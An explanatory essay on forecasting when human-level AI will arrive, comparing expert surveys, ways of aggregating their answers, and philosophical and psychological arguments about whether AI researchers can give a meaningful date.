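# Why AI researchers hesitate to predict human-level AI, and how much their caution should count

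## What it means to be reluctant to predict AI's arrival

People have tried to forecast when machines will match human intellect for about as long as AI research has existed, and the field still has no settled method. Governments, companies and students choosing careers would all like a date. Many of the researchers who seem best placed to give one decline, name a year decades away, or offer a range too wide to be much use for planning. Observers disagree about whether this caution is justified by the evidence or is a habit left over from the failed predictions of earlier decades.

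Expert opinion on AI progress can change within months. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls that the programmer Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) would need another decade to work properly. Two months later, after trying some new ones, Karpathy compared their effect on the profession to a magnitude-9 earthquake. His forecast concerned useful agents, though, which are a lower bar than human-level AI.

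### What is supposed to arrive

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most or all intellectual work at least as well as people. Definitions vary, which matters when comparing predicted dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, uses the term for systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. It also lists several alternatives, including a stricter one that requires systems to equal the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task. "Transformative AI" is defined by its effects rather than its abilities, as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

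Two more terms come from the AI Impacts surveys, the largest polls of AI researchers. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor is the point at which people could build machines to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than humans. The median answers in the 2023 survey were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation, even though the two sound nearly equivalent.

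Forecasters may also have different stages in mind. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capable system first exists, probably inside the company that made it, when it spreads into ordinary products and workplaces, and when it measurably affects jobs, productivity or security. The gaps between these stages can be long or short. Factories in the United States adopted electric power two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 could both be right.

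Even a careful definition of AGI leaves it unclear exactly when AI would qualify. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can see it clearly from the valley and plan for it, but as they climb into it they cannot tell which step took them inside. Ord thinks this unclear stage has already begun, and cites a February 2026 article in *Nature* arguing that the AI of the day should count as AGI. This vagueness alone may explain some of the reluctance to name a year. Forecasters can mostly avoid it by choosing a specific threshold, such as Ord's, which is AI that could take over the world if its aims were bad and that is doubling the pace of science. But a threshold does not remove every difficulty, since Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, working in the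 same organisations and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

### Declining, answering late and answering wide

In this field, a timeline is a person's or group's probability distribution over the years when a given level of AI might arrive. People usually quote the median, the year by which they think arrival is as likely as not. Some also give an 80% interval, which leaves a 10% chance that that level of AI will arrive before the interval and a 10% chance that it will arrive after.

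Three different behaviours are described as caution about timelines. Some researchers give no date. Sarma and colleagues survey other people's forecasts at length but offer no definitive timeline of their own, because they think such precision would mislead. Others give a late median. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. That now counts as late, although a few years ago a "long" timeline meant no sign of AGI for at least thirty years. Others give a very wide range. Ord's 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years.

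Invented numbers make the difference easier to see. Suppose that, at the end of 2026, a minister consults three researchers.

- Researcher A declines to give any date or probability.
- Researcher B puts the chance of AGI at 10% by the end of 2030 and 50% by the end of 2060.
- Researcher C puts it at 1% by the end of 2030 and 50% by the end of 2060.

B's and C's forecasts can justify opposite decisions, even though a newspaper would report that they agree because both give a median of 2060. Suppose a minister could spend 3 billion on preparations that would avert 100 billion of harm if AGI arrived by the end of 2030, but would be worthless otherwise. B puts the chance of arrival by then at 10%, which makes the expected saving 10 billion, so the minister should spend the money. C puts it at 1%, which makes the expected saving only 1 billion, so the minister should not. The decision depends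 on whether that chance is above or below 3%, the ratio of the cost to the harm, and not on the median.

C is claiming to be 99% sure that AGI will not arrive in the next four years, a strong claim that needs strong evidence, even though C sounds more sober than B. Both expect AGI to arrive late, but B allows for a wide range of dates, while C nearly rules out the next four years. A gives no forecast, but the minister must still decide whether to spend the money. A minister who takes A's silence as a reason to do nothing is acting as though the chance were under 3%, a figure that A never gave.

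A wide range also doesn't require a late median. Ord's own median is 2038, and he gives about a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years of March 2026. If B has the same kind of AI in mind, Ord's probability for the near future is about twice B's, while C's is a tenth of B's, even though B and C have the same median. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario and is prominent among those who expect AGI soon, has a median of 2030. His distribution peaks in 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance of arrival by that year, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to after 2050.

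The usual division of forecasters into "short" and "long" camps hides a good deal of overlap. One person stresses that AI could transform the world within a few years, because that would matter so much if it happened. Another stresses that it will more likely take ten or twenty. Ord points out in the Forethought essay that both statements are true of his own probability distribution. This is a reason to ask any cautious expert for more than one number, although B and C still disagree, since their distributions differ.

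### When the odds are unknown

Researcher A might reply that the minister is asking for something that does not exist. The classic statement of that position comes from the economist Frank Knight. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), he complained that people use "risk" in everyday speech for two different things. Sometimes people can measure the chance, as when an insurer knows how many houses in ten thousand burn down each year. Knight kept the word "risk" for these cases, and thought that a measurable uncertainty was in effect no uncertainty at all, because a business can plan for it. He reserved "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can measure the chance. He wanted to explain profit, which he thought perfect competition would eliminate if businesses faced only the measurable kind.

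The present-day term "deep uncertainty" is broader than Knight's uncertainty. According to RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, it exists when experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, what probabilities to assign, or how to value the possible outcomes. B and C each have a definite probability in mind, so neither is uncertain in Knight's sense, but a minister who has heard both and cannot tell which to believe is deeply uncertain. For such cases, RAND advises planners to look for a policy that holds up tolerably across many plausible futures, rather than the best policy for a single forecast, and to build in ways to change course. In the example, that might mean finding the part of the 3 billion that would be worth spending even if C were right.

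Ord starts from much the same disagreement, but he argues that when informed people differ for years, the right response is a broad distribution, because a narrow one implies that almost everyone on the other side is mistaken. He grants that a politician who heard this explained might sum it up as "no idea when it will happen", and he thinks that is a fairer summary than "4 years". A very wide range and a refusal to predict can therefore sound alike in conversation, but the minister can use the probabilities in a wide range to calculate an expected cost.

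Ord insists that neither answer justifies inaction. A mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year cannot carry on as if it will stay quiet just because experts find that credible too. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Wiblin (2026) lists treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual among the errors Ord meets most often. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, uses a similar example in its review of forecasts, *Shrinking AGI timelines*. If 30% of experts say that an aeroplane will explode and 70% say that it won't, their disagreement is no reason to board. Both examples are convincing partly because the precaution is easy to take. Missing a flight does little harm, and 30% is a high probability. With a 1% chance and a burdensome precaution, the same reasoning could favour carrying on as usual, which is why it matters so much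 whether B or C is nearer the truth.

### Kitchens and base rates

A forecast can be based on an inside view or an outside view. Suppose a couple want to know how long their kitchen renovation will take. They could take the inside view and estimate from the details of their own project, adding up the time for each job (a week to strip the room, three for plumbing and wiring, four for cabinets and tiling) to get two months. Or they could take the outside view and look at how long other people's kitchens took. According to KBB's *Renovation Activity Holds Steady, Houzz Study Finds*, kitchen projects average 9.5 months of planning and 5.8 months of construction.

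The other kitchens are the reference class, the past cases the couple compare their own with. A base rate is how often an outcome occurred within that class. If their builder finished four of the last twenty kitchens within two months, the base rate for finishing that fast is 20%. In *‘What’s my Lego?’*, Flyvbjerg and Gardner describe a small, carefully planned kitchen in Brooklyn that took eight times as long as its owners had intended. They advise people to treat any project as "one of those" and to start from the results of past projects in its category.

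In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman tells the story behind the two terms. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year, the members privately wrote down how much longer they needed, and their guesses clustered around two years. Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The book took eight years. Fox had known all along how similar teams had fared, yet his own estimate had been in line with everyone else's, so even an expert's forecast can leave out relevant evidence the expert already knows.

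Kahneman calls the near-perfect match in that case a fluke, and recommends the outside view only "if the reference class is properly chosen". The forecaster then starts from the base rate and adjusts it for what is special about the case. Choosing the class is hard. The couple could compare their kitchen with all kitchens, with kitchens in century-old houses or with their own builder's last twenty jobs, and each class would give a different answer. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Flyvbjerg and Gardner also report that only 8.5% of the major projects in a large database finished both on budget and on time, but if the couple applied that figure to their kitchen, they would be relying on projects such as railways and museums. Drawing a base rate from past cases that differ from the present one in ways that matter to the outcome is called reference-class failure.

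With kitchens, experience eventually shows who estimates well. A forecaster is well calibrated when events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that rain falls on roughly 30% of the days given a 30% chance. Checking this takes many resolved forecasts, but AGI will arrive at most once, and Sarma and colleagues note that experts necessarily lack a track record on it. Waiting would help little unless AGI arrived early. If 2030 ends without AGI, someone who began evenly split between B and C should still give B a 48% chance of having had the better forecast, because B also thought AGI would probably not arrive in those four years. An early arrival would raise that chance to 91%, but by then it would be too late for the minister to prepare.

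Skill at forecasting other things could substitute for a track record on human-level AI, but the people who have that skill are often not AI experts. A domain expert has specialist knowledge of a field, here usually AI research. A superforecaster is a generalist whom organisers of forecasting contests have picked out for high accuracy on short-term questions. 80,000 Hours observes that a person can publish AI papers as a specialist in one type of algorithm without being good at judging trends across the whole field, or well calibrated about them.

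### Where the dispute lies

Defenders of the cautious researchers say the evidence requires caution. They argue that AGI depends on discoveries nobody has made, and that honest people don't put dates on such discoveries. Critics reply that the researchers rely on the wrong comparisons, especially the many failed predictions made when computers were far weaker and the field had far less funding.

The two sides may be arguing about different kinds of behaviour. Researcher A's refusal depends on whether usable probabilities exist at all, and a better reference class would help the minister only if A accepted it. The critics have a stronger case against a late median, at least one based on past disappointments, because a different comparison could move it by decades. A range as wide as Ord's already allows for several comparisons, and only unusually good evidence would show that it should be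 narrower. If past failures are a poor guide to the next four years, C, unlike B, who gives the same median, needs another reason to be 99% sure that human-level AI won't arrive in that time.

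## What AI researchers say when they are asked for a date

AI researchers are much more willing to name a year in private than in public. For *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), the writer Martin Ford interviewed 23 prominent people in the field and asked each for the year by which there would be at least a 50% chance of human-level AI. Eighteen gave a year, but only two of them let Ford print their names beside their answers: the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who said 2029, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who said 2200. Those were the earliest and latest of the eighteen answers, which averaged 2099.

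Five of Ford's interviewees, like researcher A, gave no date, and sixteen more would give one only anonymously, so the only named forecasts were the two extremes. The sixteen may have feared embarrassment or thought their guesses too weak to defend in print. Some experts also decline to give estimates on related subjects. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a comparable loss of control, before 2050. Three mathematics professors put it at 60–80%, others thought it low, and a third group replied that far too little is known for an estimate, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*.

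Few researchers refuse to answer once they have started a confidential questionnaire. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, reports in *FAQ* that an average of 96% of the people who saw one of the ordinary questions in the 2023 survey answered it. Even the most skipped question, on how many years it would take to automate the job of AI researcher, got answers from 90%. Some people may have refused earlier, since 85% of those AI Impacts contacted never took part, and the invitation told them that the subject was "the future of AI progress". Grace mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that about 10% of non-respondents stayed away because of their opinions, but she doubts the true share is that high. Outright refusal is probably a minority position, at least when no name is attached.

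### Four surveys, 2016 to 2024

AI Impacts writes to every author it can reach who recently published at certain leading AI venues. It used two conferences in 2016 and 2022, and five conferences and a journal from 2023 on. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports 2,778 responses from 18,459 working addresses, a rate of 15%. The team offered everyone $50 after a pilot in which it paid only half the invitees. To keep the questionnaire short, it showed most questions to a random subset of people, so 1,714 answered the one about HLMI (machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people) and 774 the one about full automation of labor.

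AI Impacts ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio (2026), a Hungarian news site, reports that the team sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 replies, about 10%. The team analysed 1,580 of the replies after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labor | Gap |
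|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The 2022 survey's date for HLMI sometimes appears as 2059, the figure in AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022). The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) explains that small changes to the code and data cleaning later moved the date by a year.

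The expected date for HLMI barely moved between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, and another five years earlier by the end of 2024. Researchers thought HLMI was 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away in December 2024. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal version of the same paper, that respondents from the four new venues and the two original ones held similar opinions, so the wider pool of venues doesn't explain the jump in 2023.

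The claim that AI researchers expect human-level AI around 2060 is out of date, because it reflects what they thought before ChatGPT. Even the 2024 answers are two years old and predate the agents that changed Karpathy's mind.

The surveys do show a considerable chance of HLMI in the near term. In 2023 the combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2027, only about four years ahead. Researcher B gives the same chance over the same length of time, so on this evidence B is closer than C to the average of the field, although individual forecasts vary widely around that average.

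### Every task or every occupation

An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could presumably do every occupation too. Consistent respondents would therefore date full automation of labor at most a little later than HLMI, but in every survey respondents have dated it more than half a century later. AI Impacts randomly assigned who saw which question, so differences between the groups of respondents are unlikely to explain the gap.

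Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates for full automation are later, but they offer several possibilities. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so people answering the full-automation question may have allowed for wars or collapses. They had also just considered four specific jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases might push a date back. The largest group of suggestions, 91, was in computing and mathematics, compared with 56 in healthcare. Some respondents may also have considered physical work only when asked about occupations, or may have estimated when machines would be adopted, even though they were told to consider only feasibility.

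The difference in assumptions about disruption is unlikely to explain the gap between the HLMI and full automation forecasts on its own. In the 2023 forecast, the chance of HLMI reaches 80% in about 2110. Suppose respondents thought of full automation as the same event, and that any disruption would prevent it for good. To give full automation only a 50% chance by about 2110, they would have to put the chance of such a disruption at nearly 40%. That would be very pessimistic for people who, in the same survey, mostly expected advanced AI to do more good than harm.

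### Asking for years or for probabilities

AI Impacts also asked the question in two forms. It asked half of the respondents how many years it would take for the probability of arrival to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It asked the other half for the probability of arrival within three periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. People with a settled view should give the same forecast either way. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, published the unprocessed answers from 2023. The median answers were as follows.

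| Median answer in 2023 | HLMI | Full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 10% |

When AI Impacts asked how many years it would take for HLMI to become as likely as not, the typical respondent said 20. When it asked for the probability of HLMI within a given number of years, the typical respondent gave only 30% for 20 years and did not reach 50% until year 40. The combined forecasts also differ by a factor of two, at 17 and 34 years, or roughly 2040 and 2057. Grace and colleagues found the same tendency in 2016 and 2022. They don't know which form of the question is more accurate, so they weight the two equally to get the published year of 2047.

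At least half of the people asked for the chance of full automation within ten years gave zero. They were more certain than Researcher C, who allows a 1% chance of AGI in four years. Among people asked about HLMI in the same way, the median answer was 10%. A minister could therefore hear an answer like B's or C's from the same research community, depending on how the question was worded.

Both sides of the larger dispute could cite this instability. People who think no usable probabilities exist can argue that respondents who had them would not change their answers so much when the wording changes. Critics of late dates can point out that the latest date comes from the wording with the most reminders of hard cases. Neither inference is secure, because respondents spent perhaps 15 minutes on the whole questionnaire, and people often give unstable answers to questions they have barely considered.

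### From thousands of answers to one year

The headline year is the year when the respondents' average probability reaches 50%. Each respondent supplies three points, for instance a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. The analysts fit a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to these points to get that person's probability for every year. They then average all the respondents' probabilities for each year. In 2023 the headline year was 2047.

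The fitted curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it cannot always pass through three points. In one case Adamczewski shows, a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the curve turned it into 99.98%. More flexible curves fix this, but they hardly change the overall result.

The method of averaging matters more. Averaging the years isn't sensible because a few people write in enormous numbers. The mean answer for the time until a 50% chance of HLMI was 1,310 years, while the median was 20. Averaging the probabilities avoids that problem but gives a confident minority a lot of influence over the early years. The mean chance of HLMI within ten years was 18%, while the median was 10%.

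Adamczewski's preferred analysis takes the median and pools the answers about tasks with those about occupations, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. For HLMI alone, the original method gives 20% by 2031, 50% by 2047 and 80% by 2110. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is better than the mean here, and only moderate confidence in pooling the two questions. The 2023 answers can therefore support a headline date of 2047, 2073 or 2116, and Adamczewski finds that others have reported 2047 far more widely than 2116.

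The choice of averaging method can change the minister's decision, as the answers from researchers B and C show. The minister should pay for preparations if the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 is above 3%. B says 10% and C says 1%, so a simple average is 5.5%. If C had said 0.1%, the average would barely change, to 5.05%, even though C would be much more confident. Another method, the geometric mean of the odds, gives more weight to answers near 0% or 100%. It gives about 3.2% in the first case and 1.0% in the second, so C's lower answer would reverse the decision. Adamczewski could not apply this method to the survey without altering the data, because many respondents' curves reach 0% or 100%, and a single such answer outweighs all the others.

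Researchers also disagree more than an average shows. In Adamczewski's pooled analysis, a quarter of them put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. They don't seem to realize how much their views differ. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist, only 10% chose "a lot".

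### Do senior researchers give later dates?

The debate about caution is mostly about eminent researchers, who are a minority of survey respondents. The median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area of AI for five years. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person AI Impacts contacted.

In 2023, AI Impacts compared senior and junior respondents' views on how badly things might go, but not their predicted dates. About 58% of all respondents gave at least a 5% chance that HLMI would have extremely bad effects, such as human extinction. The share was 56% among those with more than 10,000 citations and 48% among those with 20 or more years in their current field. These figures don't show whether senior researchers expect HLMI later, since how dangerous someone thinks it will be doesn't determine when they expect it.

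In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled four groups, including the 100 most-cited AI authors, and received 170 replies. They asked about machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, a lower bar than HLMI as AI Impacts defines it. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports a median date of 2040 for a 50% chance of such machines. Among the 29 who replied from the most-cited group, the median was 2050. Ford's interviewees were more eminent than most survey respondents, and their average date of 2099 was decades later than the 2061 estimate from AI Impacts' survey two years earlier.

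Both comparisons are weak evidence that senior researchers give later dates. Müller and Bostrom's ten-year difference is based on answers from 29 people. Ford's figure is an average of the years given, so late answers such as Brooks's 2200 raise it considerably. Both sources also predate the sharp change of opinion after 2022, and senior researchers may have changed their estimates more or less than junior researchers since then.

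A researcher's employer may matter as much as seniority. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from universities and AI companies in August and September 2025. The interviewees disagreed on basic questions about timelines, and the academics were more sceptical than staff at the leading companies that AI could improve itself explosively. Portfolio reports that the 2024 survey probably has too few researchers from those companies, because the companies publish less and less at the venues where AI Impacts finds people to survey. If the academics' greater scepticism extends to dates, the 2042 median is somewhat later than a fuller sample would give.

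Other biases could make the published date too early or too late. Sarma and colleagues warn that expert surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. But people who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely as average to respond, and those who did respond expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than the rest. Their lower response rate makes the published date slightly too late.

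### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies the accuracy of forecasts, puts questions every month to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel includes AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. It also includes around 1,400 especially engaged members of the public (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). The institute can ask the same people a question again to see whether they have changed their minds, whereas AI Impacts polls a new set of authors each time and has to infer any change of opinion.

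In April and May 2026 the institute asked panellists about AGI. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panellists estimated the chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. They then gave the year they expected this to happen if it happened at all.

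The median expert gave an 80% chance, and a median year of 2050 on the condition that it happens. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) has a heading that gives 2050 as the median forecast without that condition. It is easy to read this as an even chance of AGI by 2050, but the figures imply a lower one. Multiplying each conditional probability by 80% gives:

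- a 20% chance by 2039, the year by which experts put the conditional chance at 25%;
- a 40% chance by 2050, where the conditional chance is 50%;
- a 60% chance by 2065, where it is 75%.

The overall chance therefore passes 50% between 2050 and 2065. If it rises evenly over those fifteen years, it passes 50% halfway through, in about 2057 or 2058. This calculation is only illustrative, because the chance may not rise evenly. The 80% and the years are also medians of separate answers, so perhaps no panellist holds this combination of views.

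LEAP's implied median is about fifteen years later than the AI Impacts survey's 2042 date for HLMI. This is odd, because LEAP's definition leaves out physical work and so should be easier to meet, and its panel answered more than a year later, when AI was better. The two groups differ, since LEAP includes economists and policy researchers. LEAP's question also refers to every occupation, and such wording seems to produce later answers in the AI Impacts surveys. The panellists were also predicting when most of the panel would agree that AGI had arrived, which could be some time after a suitable system first existed.

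The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a conditional median of 2047, so generalists with no career in AI gave almost the same answer as the experts. This is evidence against the idea that AI researchers give late dates because they remember their own disappointments. The evidence is weak because superforecasters tend to start from base rates and could be using the same reference class.

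Predictions about a panel's future opinion are also easy to misreport. The institute's first summary, *Introducing LEAP*, stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. A reader objected that panellists had not given that probability. The corrected wording is that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say in 2030 that events most closely match the rapid scenario. This is a different claim, because an expert could be certain that 23% of the panel will choose that scenario and therefore certain that most of the panel will not.

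### Doubts about current methods

The survey result that sceptics of early AGI cite most often does not include a date. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main scientific societies, published its *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, which included a poll of 475 people, most of them academics. In the poll, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

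The view that scaling alone will fail is about method, and someone can hold it and still expect AGI soon if they also expect new ideas soon. The companies that are scaling up their models are also looking for such ideas. Respondents may also have disagreed about how much a method has to change before it no longer counts as a current approach.

In a small poll from October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers who had published on AI or contributed to such work about both methods and dates. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five. Together, 66% thought AGI was at most five years away. But 52.4% of respondents thought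 that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The two groups add up to more than 100%, so at least 19 of the 103 belong to both. Unless they were confused about the questions, most of them presumably expect the breakthrough within five years.

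## The case that no date can be given

More than half of the researchers in the Cybernews poll thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough. People who refuse to give a date can fairly ask how anyone would know when that breakthrough will come. Philosophers have built a general argument on this point. A second argument comes from research on expert judgment, and a third from a dispute over what probabilities a government may act on. If sound, all three arguments count against late dates as much as early ones.

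### Predicting knowledge that nobody has

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known version of the philosophical argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), a book against theories, such as Marxism, that claim to foresee the course of history. In outline it runs:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
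3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

Few people would dispute that knowledge shapes history, so the argument depends on whether the growth of knowledge is unpredictable. According to Mises Wire, a libertarian online magazine, Popper thought it was, because anyone who could predict a piece of future knowledge would already have it. *Can we predict the future course of history?* illustrates this with the internet. Someone in 1957 with a clear idea of how the internet would work would already have made the discovery. Popper thought the same limit applied to computers, because a calculating machine cannot work out its own future results before it reaches them.

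In *After Virtue* (1981), the moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre made the same point with a story. Someone in the Stone Age predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. Asked what a wheel is, the forecaster describes a rim, spokes and a hub, then realises that describing the wheel has already invented it, so its invention can no longer be predicted. MacIntyre applied this only to inventions that require a radically new concept, not to improvements such as a slightly better wheel.

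The physicist David Deutsch applies this line of thought to AI. In an essay on the website of the Oxford Martin School, Deutsch argues that AGI must be possible, because a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can emulate anything that physical objects do, brains included. But *AGI and the Beginning of Infinity* quotes Deutsch's view in 2011 that the field had made no progress because "we do not understand how creativity works", and that programming an AGI would not be difficult once somebody did. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch reserves the word "prediction" for conclusions that follow from good explanations, and calls a claim to know what nobody can yet know "prophecy". *Worldview iPeople*, an entry for a prize on the future of AI, explicitly concludes that putting a due date on AGI is prophecy, and that nobody can predict how fast knowledge grows either.

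On this view, AGI could be very close or very distant. If the programming is easy once someone has the idea, a single insight next year might be enough, and there might be no visible progress towards AGI before it. Deutsch's view therefore doesn't support Researcher C's near-certainty about the next four years.

### Does ignorance of the discovery rule out a probability?

MacIntyre's forecaster fails because predicting the wheel requires describing it. Someone who predicted only that people would find an easier way to move heavy loads within a thousand years would have invented nothing, and would have had a reasonable chance of being right. Popper accepted that the argument still allows many social predictions, such as an economist's prediction of what will happen under stated conditions. Popper and MacIntyre give a strong reason to think that nobody can describe a radically new idea in advance.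 The prize essay's argument also depends on the claim that nobody can estimate how likely such an idea is to appear within a given period, which doesn't follow.

Computer chips are a good counterexample. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, noticed in the 1960s that the number of components on a chip was doubling at regular intervals. Manufacturers kept up a similar pace for decades, using techniques that nobody could have described at the start. The example is imperfect, because Sarma and colleagues point out that the industry adopted the trend as a shared plan. Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep up. AGI forecasts can also affect what they predict, as optimistic ones attract money and talent and pessimistic ones may drive them away. However, chip makers were repeatedly improving a product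 they already understood, while AI researchers, if Deutsch is right, lack the central idea.

A forecaster can estimate how often large discoveries come, but also needs to know how many are still missing. Suppose, for illustration, that discoveries of the necessary size arrive at random, once every 15 years on average. The average number in four years is then *m* = 4/15, or about 0.27, and the standard formulas for random arrivals give the chance that enough come in that time.

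| Discoveries still needed | Formula | Chance within four years |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 − e^(−*m*) | 23% |
| Two | 1 − e^(−*m*)(1 + *m*) | 3% |
| Three | 1 − e^(−*m*)(1 + *m* + *m*²/2) | 0.3% |

The minister's threshold is 3%, so the spending is clearly worthwhile if one discovery is missing, borderline if two are, and a waste if three are. Someone who thought the three cases equally likely could average them and answer 9%, close to researcher B's 10%. Deutsch could reasonably ask what justifies treating them as equally likely, when nobody who lacks the explanation can know how many parts it has. Only this part of his argument seems right. People can give a probability without knowing what the discovery is, but their answer depends heavily on a guess about how many discoveries are missing.

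Some experts don't think that AGI needs a discovery of this kind. Sarma and colleagues describe one camp that expects incremental improvements to current designs to suffice, which implies AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. A second camp thinks targeted innovations will be needed and expects AGI in the mid-2030s or 2040s. A third thinks today's methods will hit fundamental limits, which puts AGI in the 2050s or later. Popper's argument applies most strongly to the third camp and hardly at all to the first, whose members expect more engineering rather than a radically new concept.

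Deutsch also means something more demanding by AGI than most forecasters do. He rejects the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, because an observer can't tell how much of the knowledge the program created and how much its makers put in. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he thinks that human thinking consists mainly of choosing one's motivations. Machines might do most intellectual work as well as people without meeting that standard. The minister is preparing for machines that can do that work, and they could arrive before anyone has explained creativity.

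### Expertise without feedback

Even if a sensible probability exists, AI researchers may be in no position to estimate it. The evidence for this comes from psychology. Kahneman had spent a career documenting errors in judgment, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds. They set out to find where they disagreed about expert intuition, and in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they reported that they mostly didn't. Both thought that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions:

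- The environment is regular enough that what the expert can observe now is a reliable sign of what will happen later.
- The expert has had long practice in it, with feedback that is prompt and clear.

Experienced nurses in neonatal intensive care can have both a regular environment and enough practice to learn its patterns, and some sense that a premature baby has an infection before the test results come back. People who forecast the price of a single share, or politics many years ahead, don't meet these conditions. A regular environment can still involve a lot of chance, as in poker, where players never know the next card but the odds stay the same and they play thousands of hands. Kahneman and Klein also warned that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions are met, because people can feel just as sure when they are not.

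Predicting the date of AGI fails the feedback condition completely. It may partly meet the regularity condition, since computing power and investment have followed fairly steady trends, but nobody has seen where those trends lead. A researcher with thirty years in the field has had long practice at choosing experiments and interpreting results, but none at predicting when AGI will arrive. Kahneman and Klein used the term "fractionated expertise" for this pattern, in which professionals have real skill at some of their tasks and little at others, and often can't tell which are which.

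James Shanteau, another psychologist, had earlier tried to explain why studies found experts in some professions accurate and those in others poor. *Competence in Experts* (1992) lists weather forecasters, livestock judges and chess masters among those who did well, and clinical psychologists, parole officers and stockbrokers among those who did badly. Shanteau attributed much of the difference to features of the task rather than the person, and several of those features are easy to compare with the task of predicting when AGI will arrive.

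| Experts tend to do well when | In dating AGI |
|---|---|
| What they judge stays much the same | Methods, budgets and companies change every year |
| The judgment is about things, not behaviour | Much depends on what investors, companies and governments do |
| Experts agree on what they are looking at | They disagree about what AGI is and which evidence counts |
| The task repeats | AGI arrives at most once |
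| Feedback is available | There is none until AGI arrives |
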